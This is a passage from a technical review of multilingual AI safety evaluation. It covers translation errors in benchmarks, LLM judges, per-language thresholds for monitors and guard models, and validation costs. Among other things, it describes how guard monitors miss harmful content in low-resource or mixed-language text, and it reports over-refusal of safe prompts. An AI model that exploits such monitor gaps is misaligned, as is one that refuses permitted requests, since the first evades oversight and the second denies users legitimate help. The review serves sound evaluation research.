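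A language model with safety training may refuse to translate harmful text, as GPT-4o did in a pilot test in Thai. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also refused when it was used to translate an earlier benchmark, SafetyBench, and that it altered some unsafe answers. If researchers drop the refused prompts from the translated set only, that set loses the most obviously harmful ones. A model may then seem less safe in the new language because the prompts it would have refused are gone. Al Sahili and colleagues avoided this by retrying failed translations. In two of the sets, 978 of 6,820 translations failed the first format checks, and only four were still missing at the end.

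Another 274 prompts, 1.2% of those checked, passed the format check but were still in English. They included 3.6% of the XSTest prompts. Leaving them in the test would have made an English-tuned monitor look better than it is.

Changes of meaning are harder to find. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the harmful prompts becomes harmless in translation but keeps the label "harmful". The monitor flags these only as often as other harmless text, so

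measured recall = (1 − *f*) × true recall + *f* × false-positive rate

Suppose a monitor has a true recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If translation makes 7% of the harmful prompts harmless (*f* = 7%) but their labels stay the same, measured recall falls to 84%. If translation instead makes 7% of the harmless prompts harmful, the measured false-positive rate rises from 5% to 11%. Both changes come from incorrect labels rather than monitor errors.

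To estimate how often translation changes whether a prompt is harmful, Al Sahili and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to label each version of a prompt without seeing the others. Of the prompts it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% harmless after translation, ranging from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian. Much of this comes from Gemma's errors, since it agreed with the original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. Agreement was lowest in Turkish, at 85.2%. If Gemma judges Turkish text as accurately as English text and its errors are independent of the translator's, translation changed about 4.5% of the Turkish labels. The true figure is probably lower, because Gemma may be less accurate in Turkish.

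Errors of this size could explain only part of the biggest gaps in the same study. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in English and 69.5% in Turkish. Even if a tenth of those prompts had become harmless in translation, that would account for only about 10 of the 28 points. Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.4% of the safe XSTest prompts in English and 20.6% in Turkish. If 4.5% of the Turkish prompts were mislabeled, that would have raised its refusal rate only to about 10%.

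Translation may do more damage in languages with less data than these 11. Mustafa and Wu report that even in Bengali, the LinguaSafe benchmark started with an error rate of 71%, and language models and people had to rewrite the text to bring it down to 12%. Most such errors probably don't make a harmful request harmless, but a few bad ones can still matter, as Zhang and colleagues found for the prompts with the largest gaps between languages.

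### What back-translation misses

The chrF score, which Balani and Panda used to compare prompts translated back into English with the originals, counts shared strings of characters, usually one to six characters long. *P* is the share of strings in the back-translation that also occur in the original, and *R* is the share of the original's strings that occur in the back-translation. The usual version gives more weight to *R*:

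chrF = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and word pairs, but neither metric measures meaning. The table shows scores for two possible back-translations of "How do I steal a car?", using only three-letter strings to keep the arithmetic short.

| Back-translation | *P* | *R* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I start a car? | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| How can I steal someone's car? | 29% | 46% | 41% |

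The harmless question scores higher than the accurate paraphrase.

A low score can also come from the second translator. Al Sahili and colleagues got average chrF++ scores of 56 to 71 for their test sets and think these understate the quality of the translations. A score can be too high if the second translator reverses errors in the translation, and a prompt left in English would come back almost unchanged, with a nearly perfect score. The method also doesn't test whether a native speaker would phrase a request the way the translation does.

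A language model may be too lenient when it compares a translation directly with its English source. When Gemma saw the two side by side, it judged that 99.6% of translations kept their intent or mathematical content. When it labelled the versions separately, only 92.6% of the labels matched. The researchers treat both results as a way to find suspicious items, and they have not completed a check by bilingual people.

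### Which harmful prompts keep their force

Some harmful prompts depend on their wording, using role-play or disguised instructions, so translation might weaken them. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026) compared 140 adversarial prompts of this kind from AttaQ with 140 from MM-SafetyBench, which covers real-world harms such as hate speech and misinformation. Both sets were translated with NLLB and corrected by students fluent in each language. Llama-3.3-70B then judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table gives averages for GPT-OSS 20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B over both sets. The last column gives the share left after refusals and harmful answers.

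| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The adversarially worded prompts became more effective in translation, especially against Llama-3-8B, which gave harmful answers more than 45% of the time in Gujarati and Kannada. Harmful answers to the contextual prompts also increased, but less steeply. Shukla and colleagues conclude that safety training relies on English wording patterns, which translation removes.

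The first result is more convincing than the comparison. The researchers don't report separate rates for the two sets, and they mention that the MM-SafetyBench prompts mostly produced confused replies, with few refusals or harmful answers. That benchmark was made for models that also process images. If its prompts seldom got harmful answers in any language, the smaller increase is weak evidence of how translation affects contextual harms.

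Another of their conclusions conflicts with the table. They write that far more answers were neither refusals nor harmful in the Indian languages than in English, and cite a model that answered a Kannada request for a phishing email with facts about the Kannada language. But the share of such answers was 56.0% in both English and Gujarati. They also didn't check the judge's ratings against human ratings. Judge errors alone could produce the fourfold rise in harmful answers only if the false-positive rate were much higher in Gujarati and Kannada than in English, which is possible but would be a large error.

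### Harms that English prompts leave out

Even a perfect translation tests only for the harms covered in the English original. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published from 2019 to 2026, 27 for safety and ten for general language ability. Native speakers wrote all the data for eight of the 37. Two consist entirely of translations, two are fully synthetic, and the other 25 mix these methods, often relying mainly on translation. For example, 77% of PolyGuard's training data is machine-translated.

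Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. Central Asian languages, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and many languages of sub-Saharan Africa are largely missing.

These counts depend partly on judgement. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two reviewers agreed only moderately overall, and their agreement on how much of the data was native was among the lowest. Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps in Africa, but they often still rely on English or translation at some stage. UbuntuGuard, for instance, starts from African experts' questions but uses Google Translate. For *TukaBench* (2026), data collectors wrote culturally specific prompts in English, removed those that GPT-5.2 readily refused, then had the rest translated and adapted into seven African languages. Because this filter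 keeps only prompts that GPT-5.2 doesn't readily refuse in English, a comparison on this set probably understates how much less often it refuses in Hausa or Igbo than in English.

Native authors add subjects that standard lists of harms omit. IndoSafety has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the state philosophy. AfriHate collects hate speech in 15 African languages using culturally specific keywords, and includes attacks tied to regional politics. CultureGuard makes shallower changes, replacing American Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but keeping the original categories of harm.

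People write in slang, dialect or a mixture of languages, but 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks make no allowance for this. Monitors can fail badly on such writing. In CSRT, a benchmark of mixed-language prompts, filters that block improbable-looking text stopped 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language queries. Only five of the 27 benchmarks measure false positives systematically, so most would not detect such a failure.

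It is less clear how much cultural content changes a model's behaviour. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark built around Chinese values, but to no more than 3.1% in two simpler Chinese benchmarks. FLAMES also uses more adversarial wording, so culture may not be the cause. When Oppong and colleagues changed only the cultural wording and kept the harmful intent fixed, the models' activations barely changed. New subjects may therefore matter more than local phrasing.

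When native speakers write separate prompts for each language, one set may be easier than another. In a series of hate-speech competitions, the best system scored higher in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, than in English (F1 of 0.85 against 0.81). The Bodo examples were easier, and annotators agreed on them more often. Translated prompts are therefore better for comparing languages, though native prompts can reveal harms that translated ones would miss.

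### When the judge is a language model

A judge that labels answers as harmful or safe is a monitor with its own recall and false-positive rate, so

reported harmful share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Swahili. In English, a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 22% of answers as harmful. If its recall is only 60% in Swahili and its false-positive rate is the same, it flags 16% there, and the model looks safer in Swahili than in English.

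Judges' instructions also differ on how to treat incoherent answers, as studies of refusal do. The rubric of *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, doesn't count incoherence as evidence of safe behaviour, whereas *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) tells its judges to label incoherent or repetitive answers as safe.

#### How often researchers check the judge

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that used language models as judges. Of these, 49 also mentioned multilingual or low-resource settings, and 33 of those fit the review's definition. Twenty-three of the 33 compared the judge with people or trusted labels in at least one language, two measured only the judge's consistency, and eight reported no check.

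Nineteen of the 33 papers cover a language in Joshi and colleagues' classes 0 to 3. The review's detailed tables show how they checked the judge:

| Check against people or trusted labels | Papers |
|---|---|
| In all the languages tested | 10 |
| In some of the languages | 3 |
| Languages not stated | 2 |
| Consistency only | 1 |
| None | 3 |

According to the review's tables, only two of the 33 papers checked the judge in English alone. This doesn't support the review's conclusion that researchers still validate judges mostly in English. The more serious gap is in language coverage, because Swahili, Yoruba and Maasai are the only sub-Saharan African languages in any of the papers.

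Two of the three papers that cover Yoruba or Maasai reported no check of the automatic judge. Only four of the 33 papers concern safety or toxicity, and three of those never compared the judge's verdicts with human judgments or trusted labels.

#### How well judges agree with people

Studies often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

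If a judge and a person each call 90% of answers safe, they will agree on 82% by chance. Observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5.

Safety judges have done fairly well in some South Asian languages. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the judge and native speakers labeled answers safe or unsafe, and the kappa between them was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) used four labels instead of two and found a kappa of about 0.64 for GPT-4o across 12 languages. That figure pools the languages, so it could hide a poor result in one of them.

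An automatic judge can also agree with people on most labels and still miss many harmful answers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* checked 100 answers that its judges had labelled harmful and 100 that they had labelled harmless in each language, and people agreed with about 94% of the labels. If a judge labelled 50 of 1,000 answers harmful and 6% of each kind of label were wrong, 57 of the 950 answers labelled harmless would be harmful and 3 of the 50 labelled harmful would be harmless. The true number of harmful answers would be 104, about twice the judge's count.

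*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) avoided the problem in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin by having two native speakers score every answer.

#### How the judge's instructions change its scores

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested four open models as judges in 27 languages, with nine ways of writing the instructions. The tasks didn't include safety. For each judge, the researchers ranked the instructions by the average score they produced. They then compared the judges' rankings using a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

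| Languages | Translation | Summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, French, German, Spanish | 0.46 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Catalan, Persian, Arabic | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Hausa, Swahili | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 18 languages with fewer resources, such as Yoruba and Amharic | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

For translation, agreement between the judges is near zero in the lowest-resource group, but also in Catalan, Persian and Arabic. In the other two tasks, the judges don't agree even in high-resource languages. Instructions that suit one judge may therefore not suit another, whatever the language.

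The effects on individual languages can be large. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the instructions into the language of the text, Aya's average score on a 1-to-5 scale fell by 2.16 in Yoruba, 1.56 in Hausa and 1.20 in Swahili, while Gemma's rose by 0.76, 1.19 and 1.33 in the same languages. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some languages, so bad translations may explain part of Aya's fall. For machine translations in African languages, the judges' scores correlated with people's scores at only 0.22 to 0.46. Judging whether an answer is harmful may be easier than grading a translation, but these results are a good reason to test the exact combination of judge, instructions and language.

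### What to ask of a result in one language

Native speakers should have confirmed that each prompt sounds natural and that its label is still correct. The test should include hard negatives, which need the same review because a translator can easily remove the ambiguity that makes them hard.

If a language model judged the answers, people should also have graded a sample in each language, rather than relying on an average over several languages. Each sample should include enough answers that the judge called safe to estimate how many harmful ones it missed.

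The result should also come with a confidence interval. For a refusal rate of 60%, the 95% interval is about ±26 points with 14 prompts, ±10 with 100 and ±3 with 1,000. When the same prompts exist in English, researchers can narrow the interval for the difference between the languages with a paired bootstrap. They draw prompts at random with replacement, recalculate the difference, repeat this many times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

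Al Sahili and colleagues used hard negatives and a paired bootstrap, but no native speakers reviewed the translations and no human checked the automatic judge. Their confidence intervals therefore reflect the choice of prompts but not errors by the translator or the judge, and adding prompts wouldn't reduce those errors.

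## One threshold for all languages, one for each, or translation into English

A developer whose monitor scores the same content differently in different languages can keep one threshold, set a separate threshold for each language, or translate every input into English first. Most direct comparisons of these options concern confidence gates. Separate thresholds bring the error rate in each language close to a common target, but people have to handle many more requests in languages where the model is weaker. Translation works well for short, simple requests, but its results in harm detection are more mixed because it can remove the wording that makes a text harmful.

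### One cutoff in 51 languages

A developer needs to know both a gate's coverage (the share of requests it handles automatically) and its selective error (the share of those requests that the model gets wrong). A stricter cutoff lowers coverage and usually lowers selective error too.

Yao and colleagues measured both on 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages. They sent every version to three commercial interfaces and asked each to choose among 59 intents, such as "play music", and return a probability for each intent. With the 0.9 cutoff from the first section's example, a gate can accept a request in English and defer the same request in Swahili, even though the model identified the correct intent in both languages.

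To find out how often this happens, the researchers took the requests that a model got right in both English and another language *L*, and calculated

*d*(*L*) = share handled in English − share handled in *L*

The gap in the table is the average of *d*(*L*) over the 50 other languages, in percentage points.

| Interface | Gap | Coverage, English | Coverage, Swahili | Coverage, Javanese | Selective error, English | Highest selective error |
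|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 11.2 | 59% | 36% | 27% | 5.1% | 8.1% (Javanese) |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 11.7 | 75% | 41% | 47% | 3.6% | 7.0% (Albanian) |
| Perplexity Decider | 8.6 | 78% | 48% | 55% | 3.6% | 8.2% (Albanian) |

The gap favoured English in all 50 languages on all three interfaces. Selective error stayed low, so the main cost outside English is that people have to deal with requests the model had understood. The share of such requests is

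correct but deferred = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error)

For gpt-6-luna, this is 66% − 36% × 0.942 = 32% in Swahili and 22% in English.

Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of the difference in coverage. When the researchers recalculated coverage as if the model answered 75% of requests correctly in every language, English still led the average language by 6.9 to 9.0 points. English might have had an advantage because the requests were originally written in English, so the researchers also tested 622 requests that native speakers of 16 African languages wrote, along with human translations into English. Among requests the model got right in both versions, the gate accepted the English translation 25.0 to 33.4 points more often.

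A cutoff that is merely overcautious on one task can be too lenient on a harder one. When gpt-6-luna judged whether one sentence follows from another, 11% of the answers accepted at the 0.9 cutoff were wrong in English, compared with 29% in Urdu.

#### Why calibration error misses the gap

Two languages can have the same expected calibration error (ECE) but different coverage, as the first section explained. Suppose a model answers 100 requests in English. It answers 60 with confidence 0.95 and gets 57 right, and answers 40 with confidence 0.5 and gets 20 right. In a second language, it answers all 100 with confidence 0.77 and gets 77 right. Accuracy is 77% and the ECE is 0 in both languages, but a cutoff of 0.9 gives 60% coverage in English and 0% in the second language.

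The real differences are smaller but of the same kind. Every language's ECE on gpt-6-luna was within 1.8 points of the English value, despite the gaps in coverage.

#### What carries over to harm detection

A shared threshold can also be too high for a guard model's scores in one language, as ShieldGemma 9B's is in Burmese. But the sizes of the gaps found in sorting requests by intent don't carry over to detecting harm, because the tasks differ and a guard model that gives a harmful request a low score lets it through instead of sending it to a person.

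### A separate threshold for each language

Yao and colleagues next chose a separate threshold for each language. Aziz and colleagues had done much the same for harmfulness scores, using a few labelled prompts. Yao's team found the lowest threshold that kept selective error at or below 5% on 500 of the requests, then applied it to the other 500. They repeated this with 200 random splits.

English still had higher coverage than the average of the other languages, by 17.3 points on gpt-6-luna, 18.0 on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 18.9 on Perplexity Decider. This is partly because the models are more accurate in English. Microsoft-Decision-1, for instance, was right 88% of the time in English and 80% on average in the other languages, so its gate has to defer more requests in those languages to reach the same error rate.

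With the fitted thresholds, the selective error on new requests also exceeded the 5% target in about half of the cases, but it averaged only 5.1% to 5.2%. The rule picks the most lenient cutoff that just meets the target on the labelled requests, so the true error lands above 5% by chance about as often as below it. A developer who needs the error to stay under 5% has to fit the threshold to a lower target.

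Using the English threshold for every language doesn't solve the problem either. In a smaller test with gpt-6-luna that used a cutoff fitted on English requests, selective error exceeded the target in 12 of 51 languages and reached 11% in Albanian.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Learn-then-Test is a method for choosing a threshold with a suitable margin. For a cutoff *t*, let *n* be the number of labelled requests the gate would handle and *e* the number of errors among them. The method calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%:

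*p*(*t*) = P( Binomial(*n*, 0.05) ≤ *e* )

In the version that worked best, the developer starts at a cutoff of 0.99 and lowers it by 0.01 at a time as long as *p*(*t*) is at most 0.1. The last cutoff that passes becomes the threshold. If future requests resemble the labelled ones, there is at least a 90% chance that the true selective error is no higher than 5%. If even 0.99 fails, the gate sends everything to a person.

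A cutoff with no errors needs at least 45 handled requests to pass, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just below 0.1. With one error, it needs 77. Only requests above the cutoff count, and in most languages few requests score above 0.99, so the developer has to label many more than 45. The table shows how often the method found a threshold across all languages and 200 random splits.

| Labelled requests per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
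|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

With 500 labels, Perplexity Decider got a certified threshold in every split for English but in only 12% of splits for Khmer. With splits that lacked a certified threshold counted as zero coverage, its gate handled 78% of requests in English and an average of 46% in the other languages.

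The method's results also depend on its starting point. When the researchers began at 1.00 instead of 0.99, it certified nothing for Microsoft-Decision-1 or Perplexity Decider. Neither interface returned a probability of exactly 1.00, so the first test had no data and the procedure stopped. A model that is reliable in a language may therefore fail certification because there were too few labels or the starting point was poorly chosen.

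### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee and gets by with fewer labels. Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, used it to classify news articles in 16 languages by topic, with a small model that runs on an ordinary processor. The method works as follows:

1. Take *n* labelled articles and give each the score 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct topic.
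2. Choose an error rate α, here 10%, and find the *k*-th smallest score *q*, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For a new article, collect every topic with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.
4. If the resulting set contains exactly one topic, accept it. Otherwise, send the article to a person.

With 100 labelled articles, *k* is 91. If the 91st score is 0.7, every topic with a probability of at least 0.3 goes into the set. The gate accepts an article with 0.8 for sport and 0.1 for health, but defers one with 0.6 for sport and 0.35 for politics.

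On average, the set contains the correct topic at least 90% of the time, provided the new articles come from the same source as the labelled ones. Researchers also call this share "coverage", which here does not mean the share of articles that the gate handles automatically.

When Vangala and Vangala calculated one threshold from all the languages together, average set coverage was 90.2%, as intended, but it ranged from 77.5% in Somali to 96.4% in Nigerian Pidgin. The gate deferred only 9.5% of Somali articles, and 20.5% of the topics it accepted were wrong. It therefore accepted a wrong topic for about 19% of all Somali articles, nearly twice the promised maximum of 10%.

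Separate thresholds brought set coverage to between 89.1% and 91.0% in every language. In Somali, the share of accepted topics that were correct rose from 79.5% to 94.4%, but the gate deferred 42.9% of the articles. Wrong topics accepted automatically fell to about 3% of all Somali articles, well below the permitted 10%, so a rule that limited those errors directly could probably defer fewer articles.

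#### How many labels, and from where

For the conformal method, 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough. Even with 20, set coverage was right on average, but its standard deviation across samples was 6 points, compared with about 3 with 100 labels and 2 with 200. Learn-then-Test needs more labels partly because its guarantee applies to the particular threshold the developer has chosen, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over possible samples. Learn-then-Test also limits errors as a share of handled requests, while the conformal method limits wrong automatic answers as a share of all requests.

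The labels have to come from the text the system will receive. Vangala and Vangala also classified the sentiment of tweets. When they set thresholds on one official part of that dataset and tested them on another, set coverage in Moroccan Arabic was 79.8%, even with a threshold specific to that language. Coverage returned to 90% when they mixed the two parts and split them at random.

Separate thresholds can't help a model that doesn't work in the language. The researchers tested the sentiment model on Oromo and Tigrinya, which were missing from its training data. With the shared threshold, it labelled 9.3% of Oromo and 16.8% of Tigrinya tweets automatically and was right about a third of the time, which is chance level for three options. With a separate threshold for each language, the gate deferred at least 95% of the tweets in both languages to people, which is the right outcome but leaves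 them with nearly all the labelling.

Separate conformal thresholds can also widen the gap between languages in automatic handling. When Yao and colleagues applied the method to gpt-6-luna, English's lead over the lowest language grew from 30 points with a shared threshold to 51 with separate ones. Some of this increase came from the interface rounding probabilities to two decimals. With a different conformal score, the lead grew only from 30 to 35 points.

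The developer also has to know which language each input is in before choosing its threshold. Automatic language identification is less reliable for low-resource languages, so the gate may apply the wrong threshold more often to inputs in those languages.

### Thresholds for harm detectors

A harm detector's conformal threshold needs only harmless examples, which are easier to collect. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 legitimate emails to set thresholds for detectors of phishing and spam. For a new email with score *s*, they calculated

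*p* = (1 + number of legitimate emails scoring at least *s*) / (*n* + 1)

and flagged the email if *p* was at most 0.01. With 2,000 legitimate emails, this means that no more than 19 of them score as high as the new one. The expected false-positive rate is then at most 1%. At this rate, a developer would need at least 99 harmless examples in each language for the rule to flag anything at all.

The guarantee doesn't cover recall, which can fall sharply when a detector gives only a few distinct scores. GPT-4o gave ten, so its threshold couldn't be adjusted in small steps. The conformal threshold lowered its false-positive rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, but also cut its recall from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three varied answers from GPT-4o produced 105 distinct scores and a recall of 73.2%. Guards that return only 0, 0.5 or 1, like many of the agent guards in LinguaGuardBench, would have the same problem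 with small adjustments.

A threshold based only on harmless text can also hide a drop in how well a monitor separates harmful text from harmless text. Sabadin (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if only false positives are reported.

#### Shared and separate thresholds for watermark detectors

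Tests of watermark detectors show when separate thresholds help. Watermarks are hidden statistical patterns that mark text as AI-generated. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) compared one threshold for all eleven languages with a separate threshold for each, using six watermarking schemes and three families of models. They set the shared threshold to flag 1% of unwatermarked text across all the languages together, and each separate threshold to flag 1% within its language. The table shows results for four of the 36 combinations, averaged over the languages.

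| Watermark and model | AUROC | Detected with shared threshold | Detected with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, Gemma (base) | 0.986 | 0% | 79.9% |
| XSIR, Qwen (base) | 0.978 | 21.5% | 79.4% |
| KGW, Gemma (instruction-tuned) | 0.900 | 38.9% | 41.1% |
| DIP, Gemma (instruction-tuned) | 0.823 | 19.6% | 20.5% |

In the first two rows, the scores separate well but the shared threshold is in the wrong place. In the other two, setting a threshold for each language barely improves detection. The same was true of most instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as chatbots. Detection improved by less than 5 points in 14 of their 18 combinations.

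The comparison by Nemecek and colleagues suggests that the low detection rates in instruction-tuned models are not mostly a calibration problem, although they describe them that way because AUROC stays above 0.5. Under the two-normal model, an AUROC of 0.900 gives a recall of only about 30% at a false-positive rate of 1%, so overlapping scores are enough to explain the 41% in the third row.

The Unigram failure occurred because Gemma had written some of its texts in the wrong language, which raised the shared threshold from 4.53 to 14.14. After the researchers removed those texts, one shared threshold detected 98.7% of the watermarked text, more than separate thresholds had detected before the removal. Checking the data used to set a threshold can therefore be more useful than adding thresholds. All eleven languages are in Joshi and colleagues' classes 4 and 5, so the audit doesn't show whether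 wrong-language texts or real differences between languages are the more common problem in low-resource languages.

### Who bears the cost of low confidence

Low confidence isn't always a disadvantage for the user, because some systems answer with a small, cheap model and send only the least confident cases to a larger one. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this setup in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, using three pairs of open models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. They pooled the questions from all four languages, ranked them by the small model's confidence, and sent the least confident half to the larger model.

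The share of questions sent on to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30.3 points. English had the smallest share in five of the nine combinations of models and questions, Bengali in three and Urdu in one. On average, the larger model received 44% of the English questions and 51% to 53% of the questions in each of the other languages. English questions therefore got less of the extra computing power, and their accuracy was 1.35 points lower than when every language had an equal share.

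When a gate passes low-scoring requests to human reviewers, the usual burden is unnecessary review. Swahili speakers may wait longer for an answer that the model already had right. Whether a low score harms them depends on how the request is then handled, and a reviewer who reads Swahili may not be available.

Sending on an equal share of questions from each language also sets separate thresholds, since each language's cutoff is whatever sends on half of its questions. This needs no labels, and overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the shared ranking in seven of the nine combinations. But equal shares don't mean equal error rates, because the models make more mistakes in some languages than in others. On the hardest questions, confidence was also barely better than chance at predicting which errors the larger model would correct (AUROC 0.51).

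### Translating into English first

The translate-first approach translates requests into English before they reach the monitor, without changing the monitor or its threshold. Yao and colleagues used a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, to translate all 50,000 non-English requests, then ran the translations through the same monitor.

| Interface | Gap at 0.9, original | Gap at 0.9, translated | Swahili coverage, original | Swahili coverage, translated | English lead at 5% error, original | English lead at 5% error, translated |
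|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 11.2 | 0.8 | 36% | 58% | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 11.7 | 1.0 | 41% | 72% | 18.0 | 6.7 |
| Perplexity Decider | 8.6 | 1.4 | 48% | 76% | 18.9 | 10.8 |

Translation almost closed the gap at the fixed cutoff. The last two columns compare coverage when each language has its own threshold for a 5% selective error. In that comparison, English kept a clear lead, and the improvement for gpt-6-luna was within the margin of error. Some translations lead the model to a confident wrong answer. In Swahili, selective error at 0.9 rose with translation from 5.8% to 7.1% on gpt-6-luna and from 4.0% to 6.1% on Perplexity Decider.

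These requests were first written in English, so translating them back may be unusually easy. About 18% of the translations matched the original English exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation, but the gap narrowed almost as much when these were excluded. Requests that native speakers wrote in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu are better evidence. Machine translation into English raised Microsoft-Decision-1's coverage on these requests from 43% to 81% and its accuracy from 70% to 92%. Both also rose on the other two interfaces.

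#### Tests on toxic text

The closest test of translating text into English before checking it for harm uses toxicity classifiers instead of guard models. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta and two universities used text in 17 languages that people had written and labelled. They translated it into English with four systems and scored the translations with English classifiers. They compared the results with those from running classifiers that cover each language on the original text.

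The best combination with translation had a higher AUROC than the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier had no training data from the same source. When the direct classifier had such data, translation did better in only three of seven languages. The first result somewhat overstates translation's advantage, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations after seeing the scores. When both approaches used the same classifier, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

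Translation helped these classifiers more in languages with more resources, where the translations are better. But when Llama 3.1 8B itself judged whether a text was toxic, it was more accurate on translated text in six of seven cases in the lower-resource languages, probably because it performed so poorly on the originals. The value of translation therefore depends on both how weak the monitor is in the original language and how good the translator is.

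An English cutoff may not suit translated text even where translation improves AUROC, because translated text can be blander than what English speakers write. The intent gate kept its English cutoff after translation, but the toxicity study didn't test an English cutoff on translated text.

#### What translation loses

When a monitoring system depends on translation, translation errors become monitoring errors. If translation turns 5% of harmful requests into harmless English, even a good English guard will miss most of that 5%. Llama 3.1 8B also sometimes refused to translate toxic text. Further training on translation reduced these refusals in every language, but it improved detection mainly in high-resource languages and sometimes made it worse in low-resource ones.

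Slurs, taboos and local references often have no direct English equivalent. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), a study of hateful memes, concludes that machine translation removes context that models need and that translation pipelines are unreliable for moderation. Memes are particularly hard to translate because their meaning often depends on wordplay and an image together.

In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) asked five models to label Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original and then in each model's own English translation. The label changed for 15.9% to 31.6% of posts, depending on the model. The models labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts as harmful only in English, which the researchers call "missed in Urdu".

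These figures don't show that the English labels were better, because the researchers don't report which version agreed better with the human labels. GPT-4o changed its label for 18.0% of posts but labeled only 2.4% harmful in English but not in Urdu. Its other changes were either between "hateful" and "offensive" or from harmful in Urdu to normal in English. For the two smaller open models, the researchers describe many posts changing from harmful to normal after translation. Translation may therefore have exposed some harm and concealed more.

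The choice of translator also affected how many labels changed. On a sample of 125 posts, between 12.0% and 15.2% of labels from three commercial models changed with Google Translate, and between 19.2% and 24.8% changed with a small version of NLLB-200. A developer who replaces the translator therefore has to test the monitor again.

Some developers build translation into the guard. *X-Guard* (2025) first identifies the language, sends English text straight to a safety model and translates everything else. If a message mixes several languages, a tactic attackers use to confuse guards, it translates the parts one at a time. This design can fail if the system misidentifies the language, mistranslates the text or misjudges the English result.

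Translating the input into English first removes much of the compute savings of using a probe. The activations that the model computes while answering come from the original Swahili or Amharic, so to apply the probe to English, a developer has to run the model a second time on the translation.

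## What validation in each language costs and who requires it

Developers need to test a monitor in each language to know whether it works there, even if they set a new threshold, translate requests or switch to a larger monitor. A basic test needs about 546 prompts per language. Writing and labelling these prompts for 50 languages would cost roughly $120,000 to $340,000 in wages, assuming each prompt takes ten minutes to write and two minutes to label. Finding qualified speakers may be harder than paying them. EU law requires very large online platforms to report the accuracy of automated moderation by language, but the AI Act has no such rule for general-purpose models.

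### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a monitor flags none of *n* harmless prompts. If its true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the developer needs enough prompts to bring that chance down to 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

This gives 299 prompts for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%, or about 300 and 3,000.

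A monitor has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One with a true false-positive rate of 0.5% would get through 300 prompts without a false alarm only 22% of the time. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, it would fail 26% of the time, or in about 13 of 50 languages, by chance. Using about 475 prompts and allowing one false alarm gives the same confidence, and a monitor with a true rate of 0.1% would then pass 92% of the time.

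For recall, the developer wants an estimate within a margin *w* of the true value *r*. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *w*²

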